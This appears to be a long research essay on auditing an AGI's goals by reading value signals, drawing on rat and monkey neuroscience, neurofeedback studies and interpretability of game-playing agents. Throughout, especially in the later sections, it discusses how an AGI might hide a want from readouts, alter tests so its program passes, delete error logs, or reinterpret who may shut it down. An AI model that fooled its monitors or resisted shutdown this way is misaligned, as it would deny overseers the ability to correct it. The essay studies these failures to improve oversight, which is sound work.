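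Their model is a simulated rat called Emery in a maze with four arms. Coloured landmarks show where to find meat, water, sugar and vegetables. Emery first explores at random and learns what each place offers, including the drawbacks (the vegetables taste bitter 80% of the time). In one run, the rat then needs both water and vitamins, and the model goes through these steps:

1. The two needs activate units for water and vegetables in the orbitofrontal cortex.
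2. Each of these units activates a plan in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. One plan is to approach the blue landmark for water, and the other is to approach the green one for vegetables.
3. The green plan activates a unit for bitterness, which inhibits that plan.
4. The plans compete, and the blue one wins.
5. The model locks the winning pattern in place across the orbitofrontal, cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The last of these, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, holds the plan of action.
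6. The locked pattern specifies a target. Emery turns until the blue landmark comes into view, then walks towards it.
7. Emery drinks, the thirst goes away, and the model chooses a new goal.

The rat compares its options in the first four steps. From the fifth step on, the pattern in the cortex directs its movements, and an auditor could read from that pattern that Emery is seeking water.

This is easier in the model than it would be in a brain. Emery has a single unit for each outcome, and the programmers switch on the locking in step 5 by hand, although they expect a real brain to learn when to do it.

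The goal also changes the dopamine signal. In this version of PVLV, the signal on the way to a reward is

δ(t) = Σ g_k(t) × (LV_k(t) − LV_k(t−1))

Here LV_k is the learned estimate that outcome k is close, and g_k is how active the goal of reaching it is. Suppose Emery walks away from the vegetables and towards the water, so that the estimate for vegetables falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the estimate for water rises from 0.3 to 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The signal is +0.2, a burst, if water is the only active goal, and −0.2, a dip, if vegetables are. The learned estimates are the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only those estimates at the start of the walk would have guessed that Emery's goal was vegetables.

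### Commitment to a goal

The group's later work develops this into a theory called Rubicon, after the river whose crossing committed Julius Caesar to civil war. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had proposed a theory of the same name in 1987. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, part of an online textbook, describes two value functions, one for choosing a goal and one for pursuing it. While choosing, the system weighs costs and benefits conservatively. Once committed, it gives much more weight to finishing. It also keeps its original estimates of cost and benefit active, compares its progress with them, and may give up if things go badly enough.

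The theory would explain why people put off their taxes and then find them less unpleasant than they expected. Some evidence also comes from monkeys that had to complete one, two or three steps of a mildly tiring task to earn a reward. Monkeys starting the second step of three were faster and more accurate than monkeys starting the first step of two, although both had two steps left. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the monkeys on the second step had already committed to the goal. They called the result potentially encouraging but knew of no direct test of the two value functions.

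If an AGI worked this way, a score taken before it committed to a goal could badly underestimate its persistence. It might rate a project only slightly above the alternatives and then, once committed, be very hard to distract from it. O'Reilly observed in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020) that people often find it hard to stop pursuing a goal even after they no longer value the outcome much, as when they can't stop watching a television series.

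An auditor would also need to know where to find each part of the goal. O'Reilly's 2020 account puts the outcome in the orbitofrontal cortex, the plan in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and the overall balance of benefit and cost in the anterior cingulate. The textbook keeps the first two locations but moves the overall balance to the prelimbic cortex, so the map is still changing. Individual neurons in all three of the 2020 areas respond to all three kinds of information, and the differences between areas are clearer in recordings from whole populations of neurons.

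Hayden doubts that the orbitofrontal cortex holds economic values, but still gives it a key role in choosing goals. Fine and Hayden describe the prefrontal cortex as a hierarchy of increasingly abstract actions, with the selection of goals at the top. So an auditor might find goals there even if the critics of value neurons are right.

The simulations are still simple. *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC*, the documentation for one test of the Rubicon model, describes a simulated rodent that chooses between the arms of a maze according to their benefits and drawbacks. Its to-do list includes a fault in how the model discounts reward.

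### A rat that has eaten its fill

Outcome devaluation, the test that separates goals from habits, also shows how stored values can mislead an auditor. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and lets it eat pellets until it is full. When the rat returns, the lever produces no pellets, so the rat cannot learn from pressing it that pellets have become less appealing. It has to combine what it knows about the lever with how it feels about pellets now.

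A rat acting from a goal stops pressing at once, while one acting from habit carries on. In both cases, a value stored for the lever as a cue would still be high at the start of the test, because the rat ate its free pellets somewhere else.

| | Rat acting from a goal | Rat acting from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when full | Stops pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Stored value of the lever | High | High |
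| Auditor's conclusion from that value | It wants pellets, so it will press | It wants pellets, so it will press |
| Errors in the conclusion | Wrong about the want and the behaviour | Right about the behaviour, wrong about the want |

The habitual rat could give the auditor false confidence, because her prediction would come true for the wrong reason. If she then lowered the lever's value to stop the pressing, the rat might keep pressing out of habit.

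She could better predict what the first rat will do if she read the current value of the outcome. Orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys seem to track this value as it falls, so a similar reading from the first rat, which is full, should be low. But the reading would also be low in the habitual rat, and would fail to predict that this rat was about to press the lever. Neither reading would predict the behavior of both rats.

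Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex makes an animal more likely to keep working for food that has become unpleasant, for example by being made bitter. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that the food's unpleasantness can no longer influence which goal the animal chooses, so simpler systems follow a rule such as "when hungry, seek food". They leave open whether the animal is acting purely from habit or from a cruder goal held elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala.

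Behavior that persists after its outcome has lost value is weak evidence of habit, because a committed goal can persist in the same way. An auditor could learn more by blocking the usual method. If she renamed the folder that holds the error logs, an AGI that deleted them from habit might fail, whereas one with the goal of hiding its errors would look for the renamed folder.

### A network that learns with its connections frozen

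Habits and cue values are both stored in connection strengths, which an auditor of an artificial system could inspect while the system was switched off. Some learned preferences may not be stored there. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) propose in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to run a second, faster learning procedure in its own activity.

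They tested the idea on a recurrent network, which carries information forward by feeding its activity at each moment into the next. In their simplest experiment, a two-armed bandit task, the network chose left or right on each trial, and each side gave a reward with its own probability. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs and produced a choice and an estimate of value, so it was both actor and critic.

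During training, reward prediction errors adjusted the network's connections. Each game had new reward probabilities, so learning that the left side was usually rewarded would not help. The network could do well only by finding out in each game which side was better.

Wang and colleagues then froze all the connections and gave the network new games of 100 trials. In one test, one side gave a reward 25% of the time and the other 75%. The network tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, losing about as little reward as standard algorithms do. When the probabilities were 60% and 40%, it took longer to settle. No connection had changed, so the network must have learned through changes in its activity.

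The procedure the network learned also suited the games it had trained on. When the two sides' probabilities of success always added up to 100%, a failure on the left was evidence for the right, and the network trained on such games found the better side faster. After two cues swap roles, monkeys that have seen only one of them since the swap also revise the value of the other. PVLV leaves this ability to the cortex, and another simulation reproduced it.

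The same approach worked with pictures, though less reliably. In this task the network chose between two unfamiliar images, only one of which brought a reward, and got a new pair after every six trials. The best networks learned to identify the rewarded image after one trial, as monkeys do after long practice. But only 14 of the 50 networks that Wang and colleagues trained did this well.

An auditor could not learn the bandit network's current preference by inspecting its connections, because they are identical whether it favours left or right. Testing a fresh copy would not reveal the preference either, because the network's activity resets at the start of each game and the copy would have no preference yet.

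The value estimate would not help much either. Suppose that in one game the left side gives a reward of 1 on 75% of trials and the right side on 25%, and that in another game the sides are reversed. With a discount factor of 0.9 and many trials to go, a network that always chose the better side would have a value of about 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 7.5, in both games. An accurate critic would therefore output the same number whether the network's goal was to go left or right.

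The auditor would learn more from the network's internal activity. In a similar task, Wang and colleagues found that units throughout the network encoded the coming action, generally more strongly than they encoded value. In a different task, where the odds were sometimes steady and sometimes changeable, they inhibited the two units that best tracked how changeable the odds were, which slowed the network's learning.

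Most of these networks had no separate value module to inspect. The same units produced both the choice and the value estimate, which split only at the last step. An AGI's designers could separate the actor from the critic, as Wang and colleagues did in one simulation, but a critic that shared its internal units with the actor would be much harder to audit on its own.

The experiment shows that reward can train a network to learn in this way. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because most of the simulations treat the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network and are meant to match the data only qualitatively. The preference for left or right is also only a means of getting reward, so the network did not acquire a new final goal while its connections were frozen.

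### Two plans with the same score

The mirrored games are an example of a more general problem. Suppose an AGI is working on a program that fails its tests, and its training has rewarded it when tests pass. It considers two plans, and its value module scores them as follows (with invented numbers):

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program so that it passes the tests | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
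| Change the tests so that the program passes | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

An auditor who saw only the score could not tell the plans apart. If she also saw the two predictions, she would learn that the second plan needed fewer resources and was less certain to pay off, but the same is true of many honest plans.

A more accurate reading of value would not solve this. Suppose the critic scores a plan by weighting each concept's activity, as in the example of Herd's button, and there are only two concepts, "working program" and "altered tests". The repair plan has activity (1, 0) and the other plan has (0, 1). If both weights are 0.7, both plans score 0.7. With a thousand units, activity can change in 999 independent directions without changing such a score, and the difference between an honest plan and a dishonest one may lie in any of them.

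A different readout of the same activity could separate the plans. With a weight of +1 on "working program" and −1 on "altered tests", it would give +1 for the repair and −1 for the alternative. But the auditor would first have to identify both concepts, and she might not think to look for altered tests.

### Reading the goal itself

If the auditor can identify the concepts, an explicit goal may be easier to read than a value. In O'Reilly's account, the orbitofrontal representation specifies the outcome, such as water, and not just how good it is. The system also holds this representation steady for as long as it pursues the goal, whereas a dopamine burst ends almost at once. In the Rubicon theory, only one goal is fully engaged at a time, so the auditor would not have to sort through everything the system has learned to like. Researchers have found planning inside some game-playing networks,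 so artificial systems might offer something similar.

Herd thinks developers should use such representations to choose an AGI's goals, an approach he calls goal selection from learned knowledge. As with his "set value to max" button, developers would let the system learn about the world, pause its training, and pick a goal from the concepts it had learned. He compares this to teaching an alien about kindness. You could show it many examples of people helping one another, but it might learn something slightly different, such as charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that!"

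He includes three proposals under this heading. The first is Byrnes's plan to give a high value to the concept of human flourishing. The second, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is to take a network that has developed an internal search process and point that search at a different goal. The third is to state the goal in words to an agent built on a language model.

A goal stated in words is the easiest to read, at least on the surface. Herd did not trust the language models he was writing about to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thought they could adequately understand an instruction to make sure a particular team could shut them down for adjustments. He also expects developers to prefer an AGI that does what they mean and checks with them, partly because that goal is simpler to identify.

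Herd acknowledges that his approach does not remove the problem of meaning. An auditor could read the words "this team" correctly and still be wrong about whom the system would obey.

The goal an auditor reads may also be too narrow to explain what an AGI wants. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the engaged goal usually covers seconds or minutes, while longer-term aims remain in the background as a more diffuse context. An auditor who read only the engaged goal might find that the AGI was trying to open a file. To learn why, she would also have to read the context, where the representations are vaguer and several aims may be active together.

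Some outcomes that a system keeps in mind do not direct its behaviour. O'Reilly and colleagues speculate that the right side of the human prefrontal cortex holds worries and alternative plans that are "offline", while the left side holds the goal that controls behaviour. If an AGI kept its alternatives in a similar store, an auditor could mistake a plan the AGI was guarding against for one it intended to carry out. She could check by changing the plan's representation and seeing whether the AGI's behaviour changed.

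### Goals that change on reflection

In 2025 Herd considered systems that reason about their own goals. Through such reasoning, a system might change its goal without receiving any new reward, which could make an accurate audit out of date. If the system could learn through changes in its activity, as the bandit network did, its connections might not change either.

Suppose developers tell an AGI, "Make sure this team can shut you down." Over the next two years, everyone on the team leaves and another company buys the project. The AGI decides that "this team" means the people who gave the instruction. The wording of its goal hasn't changed, and it may value obeying the team just as much, but the new staff can't count on being able to shut it down.

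The auditor probably wouldn't notice this by rereading the goal or its score. She could test the concept with cases, such as a shutdown request from a new employee and one from a founder who has left. She would need to repeat the test after the AGI has thought about its instructions, not only after its developers have retrained it.

The auditor might still get some warning of a goal change from the value module. In a Rubicon-style system, replacing a goal would involve a new round of goal selection, and the system's value estimates would help decide the result. She could prompt the AGI to consider several revisions and see which scored highest. This would be less useful if the value module gave high scores to any careful reasoning about goals, whatever the conclusion.

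### What each reading could cover

The most useful audit of an AGI built this way would probably read both the cortex and the value circuitry. The cortex would show which outcome the AGI was pursuing, and the value circuitry might show how strongly.

O'Reilly and colleagues' equation suggests one way to do this. If an auditor can read the learned estimates and the dopamine signal, she can work backwards to the strength of each goal. Suppose Emery takes a step that raises the estimate for water by 0.2 and lowers the estimate for vegetables by 0.1, and the dopamine signal is 0.15. The next step raises both estimates by 0.1, and the signal is 0.09. If the goals have not changed between the steps, then

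0.2 × g(water) − 0.1 × g(vegetables) = 0.15
0.1 × g(water) + 0.1 × g(vegetables) = 0.09

The solution is 0.8 for water and 0.1 for vegetables, so Emery mainly wants water and slightly wants the vegetables. Neither the learned estimates alone nor the dopamine signal could have shown this. Real recordings would be noisy, and the auditor would need more measurements as the number of possible goals grew.

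The method works only for outcomes that have their own value estimates. It can miss habits, which can run without any engaged goal. O'Reilly and colleagues also think subgoals with no direct link to a basic reward may exist only as plans in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where nothing distinguishes them from other plans. The equation has no term for such a subgoal, and a reading of outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex would miss it too. They write that a system able to develop new goals would be much more powerful and much more dangerous. An AGI would almost certainly need that ability, so a thorough audit would have to include the areas that hold its plans.

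## What happens when a system can influence the signal being read

Ordinary learning can change a neural code and make a readout of it less accurate. An AGI might also have a reason to change what the readout shows, because its developers rewarded good readings or because it had worked out that bad ones lead to retraining. Nobody can test this on an AGI yet, but neuroscientists have rewarded animals and people for changing signals in their own brains, and the subjects often learned to do so within hours or days.

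### A neuron and a muscle

Eberhard Fetz reported an early experiment of this kind in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969). Awake monkeys earned a food pellet when a single neuron in their motor cortex fired at a high rate, and a sound or visual display usually showed them how fast it was firing. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the activity of a newly chosen neuron by 50 to 500%.

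Pellets that arrive regardless of the firing generally leave the rate unchanged, so excitement about food does not explain the increase. Monkeys can also learn to lower a neuron's rate. *Volitional control of neural activity* (Fetz, 2007) reviews evidence of voluntary control over a variety of other neural signals. People need such control to operate a brain–computer interface.

A later experiment is closer to an audit. Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, recorded one motor-cortex neuron and four arm muscles in a monkey whose arm was in a cast. The neuron fired just before the biceps contracted, whether the monkey was bending its elbow, tensing the biceps with the cast locked, or earning juice for bursts from the neuron itself. That consistency would have been a good reason to trust the neuron as a readout of the biceps.

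The researchers then rewarded the monkey for separating the two. An electronic circuit continuously computed

S = a × (neuron's activity) − b × (activity of the muscles)

and delivered juice when S passed a threshold. The penalty b was small at first, and the researchers raised it as the monkey improved. After about 15 minutes and 100 rewards, the neuron was firing in bursts without any measurable muscle activity. Fetz and Finocchio tried the same thing with five other neurons. Muscle activity fell by 80 to 100%, while the bursts stayed about as strong as before.

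An auditor would worry more about the opposite case, in which the muscle contracts while its neuron stays quiet, because it resembles a want that produces no reading. Fetz and Finocchio rewarded this pattern for 25 minutes with the original neuron. The biceps bursts became much stronger, but the neuron's activity fell by only 10%. The monkey had already worked for seven hours and may have been tired or full of juice, so this single attempt is weak evidence about whether the opposite case is harder to learn.

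Fetz and Finocchio concluded that even a very consistent correlation between a neuron and a muscle cannot prove that one drives the other. They added that breaking the correlation doesn't prove the two are unconnected, only that the connection is flexible.

### Dopamine signals in people and mice

The ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small midbrain region, is a major source of dopamine. MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, tested whether people could raise activity there by motivating themselves. Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area*, describe the procedure for the 19 people who received accurate feedback. Lying in a brain scanner, they spent some 20-second trials thinking of encouraging phrases, memories or scenes, and others counting backwards from 300 in fours as a baseline. During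 three training runs, an on-screen thermometer showed each person's VTA activity, updated every second. The tests before and after training had no thermometer.

Before training, people could not reliably raise VTA activity with their strategies. Afterwards, they could raise it without the thermometer. Other groups saw random noise or false feedback, and only people who had received accurate feedback could raise the signal consistently. The trend in a person's signal over the whole session explained about a third of the variation in improvement, and predicted improvement better than the trends within single trials. In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a participant recalls that the bar on the screen jumped as she imagined winning a race in front of a cheering crowd of thousands.

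Other groups' results are less clear. *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain* compared 15 people who saw accurate feedback with 17 who saw inverted feedback. At the start, both groups could raise the signal without feedback, unlike the untrained people in the Duke experiment. Accurate feedback improved this ability. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* describes the evidence as mixed on whether such control lasts after the feedback ends.

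The scanner measures blood oxygen, so these experiments do not directly show that people released more dopamine. Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine itself in mice in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*. They implanted cells in a part of the cortex that handles touch, and the cells' fluorescence changed when dopamine was present. On the first day the mice received no rewards, and their dopamine rose briefly about once every two minutes.

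On the next two days, nine of the mice received a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine passed a threshold. Each reward raised the threshold a little, and it fell slowly when no reward followed. The sugar water was their only feedback, since they had no thermometer to watch.

Dopamine did not change significantly on the first day of training. On the second day, the background level climbed during the hour-long session. The brief rises became larger and slightly more frequent, and lasted 43 seconds on average instead of 12. They also came about 5 seconds before licking started, whereas before training they had come about 11 seconds after.

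The increase in background dopamine disappeared when the researchers stopped the rewards on day four, and it returned when they restored them for three of the mice. Another three mice received sugar water at random times and showed no increase. This control group was small, but it suggests that sugar water alone did not raise the dopamine.

Foo and colleagues infer that the mice could somehow sense their own dopamine levels. If so, a system may be able to learn to change a reading without seeing the auditor's display, as long as something it wants depends on that reading. The mice also kept up with the threshold as it rose, so developers who demanded better and better readings might get them from a system that had learned to change the readings.

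### Raising a signal and hiding a want

None of these experiments shows an animal or person keeping a want while hiding it. Most of them rewarded subjects for raising a signal, and the signal may have stayed accurate throughout. Someone who imagines winning a race may really feel motivated, and a mouse whose dopamine rises before it licks may really expect sugar. R. Alison Adcock, the senior investigator of the Duke study, acknowledged in Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016) that her team had not tested whether the training changed people's behaviour.

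Learning to change a signal can also change the preference behind it. People have learned in a scanner to strengthen or weaken brain patterns associated with finding faces attractive, and their ratings of faces later moved in the same direction. If an AGI were similar, training it to produce a lower reading for a forbidden goal might also weaken the want, as its developers would hope. But in the experiment with the neuron and the biceps, activity in one changed without the usual change in the other, so the AGI's reading could also fall while the want stayed the same.

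To find out which of these happens with wants, a researcher would have to reward a subject for lowering a value signal and then measure the want separately, for example by how hard the subject worked for the outcome. The experiments on single neurons and dopamine did not do this.

### Training, selection and deliberate influence

Readings of an AGI's value circuitry could fail to match what it wants because of how developers train it, because of which version they choose to release, or because the AGI tries to influence the readings.

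Suppose developers penalise an AGI whenever its value module gives a high score to acquiring more computers. Training can reduce this penalty equally well by removing the want or by stopping it from showing up in the score. If computers help the AGI with its other tasks, losing the want would reduce its reward, so training might favour keeping the want and changing only the score.

This could happen without the AGI knowing it was being monitored. When researchers tied people's rewards to activity in two visual regions of their brains, the connections between brain regions changed even though the people didn't know they were being trained.

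Selection can produce misleading readings even if developers never use the readings in training. Suppose that every version of an AGI they build has a dangerous want, and that their readout misses it 5% of the time. If they keep building versions until one passes, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 14 will pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The developers may feel reassured by the version that passes, even though it has the same want as the 13 others. If some versions lacked the want, a pass would be better evidence of its absence, but the developers would need to know how common those versions were to judge how much better.

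To influence a reading deliberately, an AGI would have to know about the monitoring, understand what follows from a bad reading, and care about the result. Byrnes accepts that an AGI with preferences about the future would, other things being equal, want control of any button that let people change its motives. It would have a similar reason to interfere with a reading that leads to retraining. An AGI that did not meet all three conditions could still produce misleading readings because of training or selection, so evidence that a system is not scheming would not establish whether its readings are accurate.

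### Why a planner and its assessors may work at cross-purposes

Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AGI would put some pressure on its own Thought Assessors even if its developers never trained it on an audit. The planner learns to produce thoughts that the system as a whole will approve of, while each Thought Assessor learns to predict one particular thing correctly. Because the planner and the assessors learn from different signals, they can conflict.

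His example is crying. When his boss once yelled at him, he very much did not want to cry, but he did because his assessors classified the moment as an appropriate time for tears. He also can't produce tears by deciding to, though he can produce a few indirectly by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain.

In this example, the planner influences the assessor only indirectly, by choosing the thought that the assessor responds to. The people who raised their VTA activity by imagining a race or parental encouragement did something similar. Byrnes thinks this kind of influence can also affect learning. Someone who hates an activity but wants to like it may eventually come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right times. This might be easier for an AGI than for a person, since the AGI's assessors would be software.

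The assessor in the kitten example is in a sense right, because sadness is a reasonable response to the thought of shivering kittens. An observer would be wrong only if they assumed that something sad had just happened. Likewise, an auditor who sees a strong reading needs to know what the AGI was thinking about, and whether it was planning, remembering or imagining.

Assessors also keep learning, which limits how far the planner can mislead them. An assessor for sweetness gets corrected within seconds, but one for dishonesty might never be if nobody discovers the lie. The planner would therefore probably have more influence over assessors of things that are hard for people to check, which are often what an auditor most wants to know about. Freezing the assessors would make this worse in one respect, because the planner would keep learning and they would not.

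### Three replies and what they cost

Developers could train the AGI on one set of signals and reserve another for the auditor. This would remove the most direct pressure on the audit readings, but it would prevent developers from using a bad reading to correct the AGI directly. They would have to change something else, such as the tasks or the rewards, and then audit it again. If they repeated this until the reading looked good, they would again be selecting for good readings.

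Developers could reduce that problem by saving one readout for a single final check. If the AGI failed it, they would have an expensive system they could not release and no unused readout for testing a repaired version. They would also have to leave some valuable tools out of the audit. Herd's "set value to max" button and a dishonesty assessor that helps set motives both shape the AGI, so neither could provide a reading independent of its training.

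An auditor could also compare several readings. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) offers some evidence that this could work. In 38 experiments, two monkeys earned rewards for controlling a neuron on one side of the brain while the researchers also recorded one on the other side. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but as the monkeys gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change. An auditor with two such readings might notice them diverging.

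However, the VTA training also activated other regions involved in learning and reward. Several readings may move together in this way, and how much protection they give depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each of three readouts misses a dangerous want 5% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it about once in 8,000 cases. But if 2 percentage points of that 5% come from a shared weakness, all three will miss it about once in 50.

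Designers could make the readouts more independent by giving them different inputs. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive information about taste but not sound, and its predictor of freezing may receive information about sound but not taste. Two such predictors would be less likely to make the same mistake, though each would miss anything that only the other could detect. Extra readouts also produce more false alarms. If each of the three independently raised one in 5% of harmless cases, at least one would do so in about 14% of them.

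An auditor can also check the readings against behaviour. If the AGI's module gives a low score to acquiring computers, the AGI should turn them down when they are easy to get and put little effort into getting them when they are hard to get. Fetz and Finocchio recommend studying the same neurons and muscles under as many conditions as possible, including rewards for specific patterns of activity. Their neuron's activity matched that of the biceps in several conditions before a new reward rule separated the two, so an auditor who ran only a few tests could easily be too confident.

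These checks have the same weaknesses as watching behaviour. An AGI might act well because it believed someone was watching, and its good behaviour would appear to confirm a false reading. When a reading and an action disagree, the auditor has to work out whether the reading is wrong or the action came from habit. For the most dangerous wants, she may be unable to arrange a realistic test that the AGI could safely fail.

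### A module that the system needs

A value module has an advantage over a passive probe because its scores determine what the AGI does. Suppose an AGI gives acquiring more computers a score of 0.8 and finishing its assigned task a score of 0.6, and always does whatever scores highest. If the score for computers fell to 0.3, the AGI would stop pursuing them and finish its task instead. A passive probe's output could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 without affecting the AGI's choice.

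If an AGI relies on the module's scores to make choices, the module is harder to falsify, because the AGI would lose something by acting on a false score. A penalty on the score would also tend to change what the AGI does, as developers intend. But this holds only as long as the AGI needs the module. Rats chose between flavoured pellets as usual when researchers silenced parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, possibly because other circuits could support the choice. If an AGI had similar alternatives, training on the module's score might lead it to rely on them instead. The auditor could test for this by changing a score and checking whether the AGI's choice changed too, and she would have to repeat the test after further training.

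The neuron whose activity became separated from that of the biceps is also a warning, since motor cortex helps control movement and the neuron was probably part of a working system. But it was one of many cells, and the others could presumably make up for whatever it did. A whole module would be harder to replace, though how much harder would depend on the design. If an AGI's actor could choose well without using the critic, an auditor would have little protection.

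The module also needs to be accurate only when the AGI is making a real choice. When nothing depends on the answer during an audit, a false score does the AGI no harm, so readings taken while it works should be more trustworthy than answers to an auditor's prompts. The auditor would still have to find out which plan a score belonged to, probably with the kind of passive probe that lacks this protection against false readings.

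An assessor that describes a plan can become less useful for auditing when the AGI also uses it to make decisions. Suppose an AGI thinks of 20 dishonest plans, and its dishonesty assessor recognises 18 of them. If the assessor only monitors, the auditor sees a warning for 18 of the 20. If the AGI also uses the assessor to reject plans, it drops those 18, and the two dishonest plans it might still carry out both have clean readings. Preventing 18 lies may well be worth it, but this assessor can't help the auditor find the other two. She would need another assessor that doesn't influence the AGI's decisions and is likely to make different mistakes.

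## Game-playing agents whose critic or goal was inspected

Some agents that play simple video games have a real critic, so researchers can compare its output with what the agent does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument rather than a second agent. In the agents discussed here, the critic affects play only through training, and the actor picks its moves without the critic's estimate once training ends. An AGI of the kind Herd and Byrnes imagine would also use its critic to choose among plans.

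### Tracing a critic's estimate to objects on the screen

An early study of this kind looked at an agent that plays CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random. The coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

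Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, wanted to know which objects raised or lowered that number. Their agent sees one small image at a time and has no memory. A single network processes the image, and only its last layer separates critic from actor, with one output for value and nine for actions. For each unit in a middle layer, the researchers calculated

contribution = activity × average sensitivity of the value estimate to that activity

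The researchers took the average while scaling the whole layer up from zero to its actual activity, so the contributions add up to the difference between the network's actual estimate and the estimate it would give if the layer's activity were zero. They grouped the contributions into a few patterns, several of which matched objects in the game. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

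Unlike a probe, this method, called attribution, follows the network's own calculation of value. It can still mislead. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both calculations give the right answer as long as the coin and wall appear together, but an auditor who saw the second would think the agent disliked walls.

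Attribution also helped explain the critic's errors. In one case the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own character, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's actions.

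The researchers then tested their interpretation by editing the network. They removed the pattern for buzzsaws from the input to the next layer, and in a separate edit they removed the pattern for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
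| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted but incomplete. Editing the agent to ignore buzzsaws raised its failure rate by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure increased this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

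This is good evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid buzzsaws, but not that it used its estimate of value, because the edited layer feeds both the critic and the actor. Although the critic helped to train the actor, deleting the value output from the trained network would not change how the agent plays.

### A critic that valued the wall and an actor that walked through it

In CoinRun, the coin is normally next to the wall at the right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

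The researchers checked what the critic had learned by comparing its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An auditor who ran this test would have had a warning that the agent had not learned to value coins.

But she would still have been wrong about what the agent was doing, because the actor had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value being at the end wall. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through that wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic should have stopped there or come back. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

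Herd argued that the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors", and this is one of those errors. In training, each level ended at the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic had experienced the space beyond the wall. The experiment shows that an actor and critic trained together can disagree in new situations, where an auditor would most need to read the critic. It doesn't count against reading a critic in familiar situations.

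Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Developers can use this remedy only if they realise that two things which always occur together in training could occur separately later.

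### Cheese and the top-right corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents, which was trained on mazes where the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

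Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, selected because the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a guess of "cheese" every time would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the fork in a straight line, even after accounting for walking distance. Both the cheese and the corner therefore influenced the agent, and which one it went to depended partly on the maze's layout.

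About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activity that corresponds to the maze. The researchers next inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. This was only decoding, so they tested whether the channels affected the agent's behavior by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent's choice, mostly through the location of the cheese.

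Another intervention changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activity levels, setting a single point in one channel to a high value. This often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze, as if there were cheese there. But the agent sometimes ignored the change, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner.

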